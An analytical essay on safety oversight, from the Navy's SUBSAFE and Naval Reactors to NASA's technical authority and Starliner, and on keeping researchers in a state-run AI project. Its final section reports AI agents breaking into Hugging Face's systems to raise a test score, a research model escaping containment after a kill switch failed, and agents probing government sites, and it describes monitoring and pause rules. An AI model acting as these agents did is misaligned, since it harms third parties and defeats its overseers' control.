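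The Navy does not count the loss of Scorpion as a SUBSAFE failure because it had never certified the submarine and because, according to Sullivan, the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. The first is a good reason to exclude Scorpion when judging whether certification works. The second is weaker, because investigators never established why the submarine sank. The Navy had also postponed some of Scorpion's SUBSAFE work to get it back to sea sooner, which left it without the program's full protection.

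The comparison with earlier decades exaggerates the program's success. Submarines of the 1920s were much more primitive, and only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. One of those three followed a battery explosion and another followed a collision, neither of which SUBSAFE was designed to prevent. The losses are too few and too varied to show how many sinkings the program prevented. Better evidence came in January 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held and the crew brought the submarine to the surface.

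SUBSAFE also declined for a time. A review that the Navy began in 1984, and intensified after Challenger, found that success had made staff complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety office in 1985, so the three-way separation that visitors now admire was partly a response to these problems. NASA had relaxed its standards for O-ring damage in much the same way, but the Navy's reviewers found their own program's problem before a submarine sank.

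Signed records are reliable only if the people who sign them are honest. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on at least 240 batches of steel cast for Navy submarines. Three decades of audits failed to expose the fraud. The metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021.

### Rickover's methods at Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, Admiral Hyman Rickover's office, has an even stronger statistical record. By 2003 it had accumulated 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. If the true rate had been one accident in 1,800 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 5 percent (e^−3.06 ≈ 0.047).

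*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman* (Bowman, 2003) describes how Naval Reactors, the office he then directed, selected and trained its staff. Rickover personally chose every member of the headquarters staff and every officer who entered the program, and his successors continued to interview candidates and make the final decisions themselves. Most headquarters recruits came straight from college. After several months of introductory courses, they spent two weeks at a working training reactor, six months on a graduate-level course in nuclear engineering and three weeks at a shipyard. Senior staff then led seminars for them over another six months.

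Problems reached the director without passing through many layers. Headquarters had only about 380 people, and about 50 of them reported directly to Bowman, including representatives at shipyards and suppliers. The captains of nuclear ships also reported to the director about their reactors. Bowman received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, a practice Rickover had started in 1949. When staff disagreed, they presented both sides to the director, and Bowman told Congress that the minority view carried the same weight as the consensus.

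When Rickover retired in 1982 after almost 34 years, President Reagan signed an order preserving the director's powers, which Congress later put into law. The director is a four-star admiral with positions in both the Navy and the Energy Department, and serves for eight years. The long term makes it hard for others to delay a decision until the director leaves, and it keeps the director in office to deal with the results of early decisions.

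SUBSAFE separates responsibility for safety from responsibility for cost and schedule, while the director of Naval Reactors is responsible for all three. Bowman thought safety should be part of everyone's job and did not want a separate department imposing it. A small group of safety analysts still checked that the staff were not "normalizing" threats, a word that recalls Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster. Naval Reactors is independent of the rest of the Navy, so an impatient fleet commander or shipyard cannot waive a reactor requirement. Inside the office, safety depends heavily on the director's judgment.

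### How Naval Reactors kept its staff

The same methods helped the office keep its experts. Bowman's section heads averaged more than 25 years in the program. An engineer who had helped design a component might become responsible for it once it was in service, which gave junior staff a reason to stay and kept knowledge with the people who needed it. Long careers also let newcomers work for years beside experienced colleagues, an overlap that the makers of Fogbank had lost. Because the government kept so much expertise in-house, it could question its contractors closely.

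These figures describe the people who stayed. Bowman gave no attrition rate, so the testimony doesn't show how many young engineers left in their first few years. The training was valuable to employers outside the Navy, particularly commercial nuclear plants. Rickover's methods did not solve retention at sea, where officers faced long absences from home. In 1969, Congress authorized special bonuses for nuclear-trained submarine officers because too many were leaving.

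SUBSAFE's own staffing was less secure. Faced with downsizing and an aging workforce, the Navy's submarine engineers began a recruitment drive in 1998 and hired more than 1,000 people, but the net gain was only 300. Sullivan told Congress that continued cuts threatened the command's ability to oversee construction and maintenance properly.

### Criticisms of Rickover

Bowman was defending the office he led. Other officers remembered Rickover as a bully who humiliated candidates, seating some in a chair with shortened front legs and sending others to wait in a closet. Elmo Zumwalt, the Navy's top officer in the early 1970s, fought him over which ships to build and resented his ability to go around the Navy to friends in Congress. Critics also complained that he held on to familiar reactor designs and discouraged alternatives.

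Caution about the reactor could endanger the rest of the ship. After Thresher sank, some submariners thought the reactor restart procedure had been too slow for a crew that needed propulsion to surface. Naval Reactors later introduced a faster one. Rickover blamed the Navy's poor quality control, and Congress found his standards persuasive.

Few people could check Rickover's power. In 1981 he was directing the sea trials of the submarine USS La Jolla when the crew briefly lost control of its depth. Navy Secretary John Lehman, who already wanted him out, did not extend his service. In 1985 Lehman censured him for accepting more than $60,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, a major submarine builder. The eight-year term preserved much of Rickover's independence for his successors but prevented any of them from staying for three decades.

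### The Columbia board's proposal

NASA and the Navy began comparing their safety practices in August 2002, before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, according to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003). That December, NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) recommended that the agency consider copying the Navy's practice of hiring extra staff to preserve knowledge. Forty Navy specialists were visiting Kennedy Space Center when Columbia launched in January 2003.

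The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited both Navy programs as models, along with the Air Force's use of an outside organization to check its rockets. It had found that shuttle managers controlled the money, the schedule and the waivers, so it recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and every waiver to them, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. Representative Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, noted that others had already told NASA much the same (Boehlert, in *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA's Organizational and Management Challenges*). The Rogers Commission was among them.

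The board's chairman, retired Admiral Harold Gehman, expected good intentions to fade. SpaceNews quoted him warning that cost and schedule pressure would return within 18 months, and that NASA should not then rely on top managers to step in.

In 2005 NASA's chief engineer began giving named experts authority over particular technical fields, as the Navy did. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced that arrangement in 2006 with one that relied more on engineers at the space centers. NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. Any of them can refuse a program manager's request, and unresolved disputes go up through the agency to the administrator.

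The new system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed another source of foam debris on its tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not press the matter further because the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, Griffin had heard the objections and took responsibility for the decision. But the final decision still rested with someone under schedule pressure, since Griffin was trying to finish the space station by 2010.

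### The Starliner flight of 2024

NASA pays two companies, SpaceX and Boeing, to carry astronauts to the space station. On June 5, 2024, Boeing's Starliner took off with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a flight of eight to 14 days. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked. After months of argument, NASA brought Starliner back empty that September, and Wilmore and Williams came home with SpaceX in March 2025.

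Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew, and NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the overheating problem. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the 312-page investigation report that NASA released in February 2026. Investigators conducted 66 interviews and found three root causes:

- NASA had managed the contract in a "hands-off" way and did not know enough about the spacecraft.
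- Boeing's engineering had let the thrusters operate outside the range for which they were qualified.
- NASA wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk.

Some participants felt that they had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers had faced in 1986. One person compared opposing the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill." The program had also been under schedule pressure for years. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, it was within six months of a planned launch date.

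The cautious side won the argument, and it was probably right. Another thruster in the crew capsule failed on the way down, and the investigators concluded that losing one more would have killed anyone aboard.

NASA did not classify the Starliner flight as a mishap at the time, although the cost was more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, who became administrator after the flight, attributed this to worry about the program's reputation, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Isaacman had an easier task than the people he was criticizing, since he had made none of the decisions, but he published the report and put much of the blame on NASA.

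### The safety panel's 2025 report

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, advises NASA but cannot stop its flights. In its 2025 report, released in February 2026, the panel found that the failure to declare a mishap in the Starliner case had weakened learning and blurred responsibility. A year earlier it had commended NASA's handling of Starliner (Tribou, in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*).

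The panel traced part of the problem to contracting. NASA had bought unproven spacecraft at fixed prices under contracts designed for services, which limited what its engineers could see and demand. Engineers who have no data on a fault have little basis for refusing a waiver. SpaceQ quotes the panel's finding that NASA's duty to manage the risk sometimes conflicted with a "services contract" mentality.

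Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) lists the panel's four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule, the same standards for every program, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. The panel doubted that NASA could maintain effective oversight after the staff departures of 2025. In *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard’s Mission* (December 2026), Cartier reported that the loss of staff and facilities had compromised Goddard Space Flight Center's ability to manage future missions safely.

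The panel formally recommended that NASA rebalance the risks of its moon landing plans, declare mishaps promptly and write contracts that give its engineers enough access. It judged that the Artemis III mission could not land astronauts on the moon with adequate safety margins, because the flight would combine too many untried steps. Two days later NASA announced changes to the program that made Artemis III a docking test in Earth orbit. Isaacman suggested that the timing was a coincidence. If so, the panel's advice matched a decision NASA had already made.

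### NASA's changes in 2026

NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman reorganized the agency in May. The offices that run missions now report directly to him, and the associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant, has also become chief engineer. Isaacman (2026) argued in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman* that taking the associate administrator out of the programs' chain of command would make that official's technical advice more objective, in line with the Columbia board's conclusions.

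The new arrangement removes one conflict but leaves others. The associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, is also NASA's chief operating officer and supervises the directors of its centers. He previously ran the Moon to Mars Program, according to NASA's *Amit Kshatriya*, so he may have to judge decisions he helped make. In July, GAO still listed the associate administrator as the official who approves each new phase of NASA's largest projects. The Columbia board wanted an engineering authority with no such duties. Isaacman also asked the technical authorities to pursue the agency's goals with "rigorous impatience," although their job includes saying no.

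Isaacman also ordered recommendations, with input from the safety panel, on how to empower the technical authorities while preserving their independence, and asked whether flight operations staff should have their own technical authority. He also wants to move some of NASA's more than 40,000 contractors into the civil service, especially in launch, operations and critical engineering. This would bring NASA closer to Bowman's idea of a government that knows enough to challenge its suppliers, but it will take time because new civil servants do not immediately gain the confidence to refuse a powerful program.

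### Do these methods suit exploratory research?

Both Navy programs had advantages that few research organizations share. Their staff mostly improve a known machine. Nearly all the Navy's reactors use ordinary water under pressure, and by 2003 Naval Reactors could draw on 50 years of operation when it wrote procedures. SUBSAFE's engineers guard against flooding and leave other dangers to others. Funding was also steadier. Bowman testified that the office asked for more time or money when it needed them, and the Navy valued nuclear submarines enough to make such requests realistic. NASA's shuttle managers, by contrast, had to absorb years of budget cuts.

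Rickover's early career weakens the argument that technical authority works only with mature technology, since he began when nobody had put a reactor in a submarine. He first built a full-size prototype on land in Idaho and ran it in 1953, more than a year before USS Nautilus went to sea under nuclear power. A second submarine, USS Seawolf, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which the Navy replaced with a water-cooled one after leaks and other trouble. Rickover kept the new technology safe by testing it ashore and then narrowing the range of designs, and a laboratory that exists to explore many designs cannot easily do the same.

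A technical authority is also harder to use in a new field, because it refuses waivers to written rules and nobody yet knows which rules matter. SUBSAFE's rules were written after an accident and needed 37 changes before they settled. Outside engineers may also understand a novel system less well than its designers, as NASA found with Starliner.

Researchers can write rules for how they run an experiment even when they cannot predict its result. After Louis Slotin's death, Los Alamos required remote control and senior approval for each critical assembly, and neither rule depended on knowing exactly how the next core would behave. Even before its technology matures, a program can also require signed records, a new review after every change and a named person with the power to stop work, but it cannot hire people with 25 years of experience in a new field.

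NASA's next moon landing shows how hard it can be to set requirements in time. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that in October 2026 the safety panel praised Isaacman's changes but said it would ask NASA to re-examine Artemis IV, now the first planned landing. The lander must refuel in space with cryogenic propellants, which nobody has yet demonstrated. A panel member reported hearing that this would take 22 launches, while SpaceX's Elon Musk put the figure at six to eight. NASA requires one landing without a crew, followed by an engine restart, but no test of the flight back up to lunar orbit. Isaacman wants astronauts on the moon before January 2029. Unless NASA requires a test of that return flight, the program can skip it without a waiver, and engineers will have no waiver request to refuse.

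## Keeping researchers in a government-led AI project

A program can give its engineers the power to refuse unsafe work only if it employs engineers who understand the work. The Navy trained most of its engineers over decades. A government-led AI project would have to start by hiring from a few private companies, which pay far more than any public laboratory.

### Proposals for state control

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at any intellectual task. The Commission wanted the government to give leading AI and cloud companies long contracts and priority access to supplies. The companies' researchers would presumably have remained company employees, as the weapons designers at Los Alamos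 are.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued that the Apollo moon program was a better model than the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project had one intended use, whereas AI has many, and they thought a secret military project would make the public suspicious and encourage a race that China might win. The choice of model would also affect recruitment, because an open program can hire foreigners and let them publish.

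Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, and they consider such a project unacceptably dangerous. One of their open questions is how it would absorb existing private projects.

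The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a government AI project now under way. The order directs the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform for AI-assisted science. The mission applies AI to research and does not try to build the most capable general models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are partners, so the department has not had to hire their researchers.

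Other analysts expect "soft nationalization," in which the government adds partial controls over AI companies as its security concerns grow, without taking them over. It might station inspectors at the companies, approve large training runs, restrict their customers or appoint board members. These analysts think full ownership is unlikely because the companies are enormous, the legal obstacles are serious and partial controls would usually be enough.

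Events in 2026 have looked more like this than like the Manhattan Project, with the government putting pressure on an AI company without changing who employed its staff. In February the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over the terms for using the company's models. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, and then labeled the company a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for a few weeks.

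Calls for public ownership also became more common that year. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the big AI companies, and officials in the Trump administration discussed taking shares in some of them. Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, said he had been warning other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026).

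Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. The companies' research would continue in something like a national laboratory, while local or regional utilities ran the computing. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wanted the government to seize the companies without paying their owners.

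Opponents answered that state ownership would slow AI down. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, rejected Senator Sanders's bill, according to Ma (2026). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed even small government shareholdings, arguing that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. Tech Policy Press published a compromise proposal in which the government would hold small, non-voting stakes without running the companies.

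### The argument that researchers would leave

The most detailed case that state control would drive away talent comes from a former technical employee of a leading AI company, jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* It imagines the dispute with Anthropic escalating until the government controls a company that no longer leads the field. With the points about pay and clearances that other critics raise, the argument runs:

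1. A few people have the skills to build the most capable models.
2. The state cannot match their pay.
3. Many of them could not get a security clearance.
4. Many would refuse to work for a government project on principle.
5. They have somewhere else to go.
6. A government-led project would therefore lose the people it needs.

Low pay, clearance rules and moral objections can each lead researchers to leave, and any one of them would be enough to harm the project if it affected enough people. But departures would do little harm if the researchers' skills were common, and few would leave if they had no other job to go to.

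### How scarce the skills are

According to jhallard, no recipe reliably produces a leading AI model. Experiments succeed or fail for reasons staff cannot explain at first, and an expert in one part of the process cannot easily replace an expert in another. A researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. A company that loses three or four key people in a month has to reorganize its teams, and the newcomers inherit systems that only the people who left fully understood. The makers of Fogbank had the same problem with their lost process.

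Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it still trailed both companies. This suggests that a team's success depends on more than the talent of its members. That adds to the risk of a state takeover, because the government could keep most of a company's researchers and still lose what made them effective together.

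Schneier and Sanders observe that the best AI models perform similarly, and that Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind. If separate teams can build nearly equal models within months of one another, no single group is indispensable to the field.

How much retention matters depends on the state's goal. A government that wants a dependable model for office work or intelligence analysis could accept one that is six months old and find enough people to build it. A government that wants the best model for cyberwarfare, where a small lead may be decisive, needs people with the rarest skills. Nearly all proposals for a national project have the second goal.

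### The size of the pay gap

Anthropic published its pay costs because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. They came to $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or an average of $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is an average of about $1.28 million a year across roughly 5,300 employees.

OpenAI's British company had an average of 110 employees in 2025 and spent about £2.3 million on each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average had been £1.1 million a year earlier, and AI researchers received the largest packages, according to a Chinese account of the same figures (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星*). Shares made up about two-thirds of the total.

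Government institutes that study AI pay much less than AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, and its job listing *Research Scientist, AISI* advertised a salary of £85,000 to £135,000. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, advertised a post at £45,505 to £51,465. The AI Security Institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose pay bands stop close to the ceiling of the General Schedule.

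| Employer | Pay per person per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, UK | About £2.3 million | Average for all staff in 2025, including shares |
| UK AI Security Institute | £85,000–£135,000 | Salary range for a research scientist |
| Alan Turing Institute | £45,505–£51,465 | Salary range for a two-year post |
| Anthropic | About $1.28 million | Average for all staff at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, including shares |
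| OpenAI, US | Up to $685,000 | Highest salary in visa filings, without shares or bonuses |
| US General Schedule | $195,200 | Highest possible salary in 2025 |

The OpenAI salary comes from Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make*. Many jobs at the company start above $200,000, according to Fortune (2026), so some new recruits earn more per year than a federal physicist can at the end of a career.

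These averages include sales and office staff, so the gap for researchers is probably wider than the table shows. Large share awards also raise the averages, and the shares could lose value. But even without shares, OpenAI's British staff earned about £790,000 on average, nearly six times the top of the AI Security Institute's pay range. The Congressional Budget Office found a much smaller wage gap, 29 percent, for highly educated federal workers.

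### Whether the state could match company pay

The government could afford these salaries. Chessen and Martell estimate that a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $100 billion a year today. Paying 1,000 researchers Anthropic's average would cost about $1.3 billion, a little over 1 percent of that. The obstacles are pay rules and public opinion. Schneier and Sanders, who want a public takeover, would put researchers on civil service pay and let anyone dissatisfied "go elsewhere."

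If the government directed the project through contracts, researchers would remain employees of OpenAI or Anthropic and could keep their salaries. Federal rules cap the pay an agency will reimburse at less than $700,000 per person a year, but agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers, and a company can pay the rest itself. The government could still control pay, however, as the Army did at wartime Los Alamos, even though the scientists there worked for a contractor.

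Employees' shares would be harder to protect than their salaries. If the government hires a company under contract, the owners keep the company, but investors may value it less if they think the government will dictate what it builds. Under Ackerman's plan, employees' shares would immediately become worthless. A government could instead buy the shares at a fair price, but that would cost far more and leave many researchers rich enough to retire.

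According to jhallard, a surprising number of the core AI researchers are worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they choose jobs for the mission, the prestige and the problems they would work on. In September 2026, a researcher left Meta one year after it recruited them with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. This weakens the claim that low pay alone would drive the best people away from a government project, but it also means that the state could not keep them with money if the work were dull or objectionable.

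Companies also worry about how money affects retention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is reportedly concerned that the company's financial rewards could make it harder to keep people who care about the mission. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would be unhappy. The answers are weak evidence of motivation, since candidates can guess what the interviewer wants to hear.

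### Staffing at the government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can recruit capable AI researchers at a fraction of company pay. Its early leaders included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The institute pays well above ordinary civil service rates and recruits by offering influence. Its job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* promises applicants "direct lines to No. 10," the prime minister's office, and describes the institute as the best place to shape both AI development and government action.

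The institute's experience is a limited guide to a national project because studying other organizations' models takes far fewer people than building one. The institute can also appeal to researchers who think the companies are moving too fast, an appeal that a project to build the most powerful model would lack. Competition for staff in London is also growing. OpenAI had about 200 employees there when it announced a new office with room for 544, due to open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

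The American institute has been less stable. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and later joined Anthropic. That June the government renamed the institute and shifted its emphasis from safety to standards, security and competitiveness. A researcher who joined for the original purpose could have found the job changed within about a year. Neither institute regularly publishes its attrition rate, so outsiders can't compare it with the companies' rates.

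### Nationality and clearances

Under the usual clearance rules on citizenship and foreign relatives, a strictly classified project could exclude a large share of AI researchers. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) analyzed papers accepted for a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38 percent of the top fifth of researchers who worked at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States.

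The companies still recruit abroad. Entrepreneur reports that OpenAI filed more than 160 new applications in 2025 for H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers. OpenAI hired more than 60 such workers from October to December, after the government introduced a $100,000 fee for new applications.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two newest models, according to Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone within hours and restored them on July 1. Had the order stayed in force, some of the company's researchers could not have used the models they were building.

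However, the MacroPolo figures exaggerate the difficulty. They record where people studied, and many of those who studied in China have since become American citizens. The government can also relax its own clearance rules. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942, and Groves cleared Oppenheimer over his security officers' objections. A project could also require clearances only for people who handle the finished model or its military uses, and leave most research unclassified.

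Dividing the staff this way would bring back the problem of compartments. Someone without a clearance might not learn that the model had behaved dangerously in a classified test. The Wen Ho Lee case suggests that relaxed rules might not reassure everyone. The job advertised by the Alan Turing Institute combines several of these handicaps. It pays about £50,000, lasts two years and requires eligibility for Developed Vetting, Britain's highest level of clearance.

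Foreign researchers may be slower to leave the country than these pressures suggest. A 2025 follow-up by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there. But that group mostly worked for universities and private companies, and staying in America is different from agreeing to work for its government. jhallard points out that the government could also use visas as leverage, renewing them faster for people at companies that cooperate. That might keep some researchers in place but make them feel like hostages.

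### Refusal on principle

Employees of AI companies have an unusual record of quitting over principle. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. Ackerman reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in the fall of 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." If the government forced a company to remove a model's built-in refusals to help with killing or surveillance, jhallard expects the researchers who designed those refusals to leave first, because they have strong convictions and can afford to give up their shares.

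People who object in public do not always resign. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyze drone footage with AI, but only about a dozen resigned over it. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, so the employees succeeded mainly by speaking out rather than by resigning. Most of the atomic scientists who objected to using the bomb also protested without leaving.

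Researchers' principles could also lead them to join a government project. Coxon left a private company because it was taking too much risk, and a researcher with that view might prefer a public project that promised to be more careful. Schneier and Sanders make this appeal to employees who joined their companies to develop AI safely. A war or a serious attack would probably also change many people's minds, as fear of a German bomb did in 1942. The number who refused would depend on the project's purpose, who ran it and whether researchers trusted its promises, and they would have very little trust at first if it began by seizing their employer.

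### Where researchers could go

California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can currently move between the main AI companies within weeks. If the government took control of only one of them, its rivals would recruit the unhappy staff, and the government would have paid for a company while strengthening its competitors. It would then be tempted to take control of the rest.

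If the government closed or absorbed every private AI project, researchers could no longer leave for one. Like weapons designers, they would have only one lawful customer. Ending the competition that raised their pay could also make them cost less to retain. Congress would almost certainly have to authorize such a takeover, given the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

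A government monopoly on advanced AI development would leave researchers no rival American laboratory to join, but it could not make them stay in the field or work hard. They could retire, teach, move abroad or publish their ideas for anyone to use. Moving abroad would be harder if other governments also took over their own AI companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the American or Chinese government might do so, depending on how it judges the risks and how suddenly AI advances. But Britain, Canada, France and others would still have reason to welcome leading researchers.

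Researchers who stayed might do less. jhallard predicts an "invisible slowdown," in which late nights become rarer, messages become more formal and people write documents to protect themselves. This is a thought experiment, but the drafted soldiers at Los Alamos behaved similarly after Japan's surrender. A supervisor would struggle to detect such a slowdown in research.

### If AI does more of the research

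All of this assumes that the project needs the researchers. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. jhallard, whose essay relies on the researchers' bargaining power, concedes that automation may remove it. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable people breaks under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and a large amount of automated research is more like an ordinary defense contractor, which governments have long experience managing.

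Both leading companies published measurements in the fall of 2026. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents, AI systems that carry out work on their own, completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given in October without help, up from 23 percent in March. Each task would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

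These are large changes in a few months, so it is reasonable to expect that a laboratory will soon need fewer people for the same amount of work. They do not show how many researchers a project could lose without falling behind. An agent that leads a piece of work under supervision still needs a supervisor, and when an agent completes 46 percent of its tasks, someone has to identify the ones it failed. The tasks also last a few hours, whereas the skill that companies pay most for includes deciding what a team should work on for the next six months.

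Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 950 mainly carry out experiments and 50 decide which experiments to run. If AI takes over half of the experimental work, the laboratory could keep up its pace with 475 fewer people. It would still depend on the same 50, and each of them would direct a larger share of its output. The state would need to persuade fewer researchers to work on the project, but it would lose more if one of them refused.

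The companies' spending is more consistent with this picture than with a collapse in demand for researchers. Anthropic's average pay passed $100,000 a month in the same quarter that it reported Claude led a fourth of its research work, and OpenAI plans to more than double its London staff. Share prices and competition for customers also explain some of this spending, so the evidence is not conclusive.

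Automating research would also mean buying a lot of AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or nearly $600,000 over a working year. The state would need the best models, which the companies have. It could demand a copy, but jhallard estimates that the copy would fall behind the leading commercial models within about three months unless the company kept improving it. A government that wanted to replace uncooperative researchers with AI would therefore depend on those same researchers to supply it at first.

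Dependence on individual researchers may lessen over time. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and jhallard thinks the most likely long-run outcome is "nationalization by patience," in which the government waits until the companies no longer need many people who could quit. But waiting would risk a shortage of experts, because junior researchers now learn judgment by running the small experiments that AI is taking over. If companies stop hiring them, the remaining experts will have fewer successors, and a state that takes charge later could find nobody left to teach the next group, as the nuclear weapons complex did.

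## Safety and dissent in a government-led AI project

A government-led AI project would probably have more trouble keeping researchers than AI companies do. It could still be worthwhile if it made AI development safer, which depends on how carefully the companies already work.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on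 the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned run stayed on hold.

OpenAI also adopted a new rule for pausing work. Automated monitors watch the models for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorized access. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. The Navy's SUBSAFE program also requires work to stop when there is doubt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

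OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Late in September, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

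In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to alignment and similar work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

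Outsiders could check some of this work. METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misaligned behavior as of July. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing non-public examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the review but did neither.

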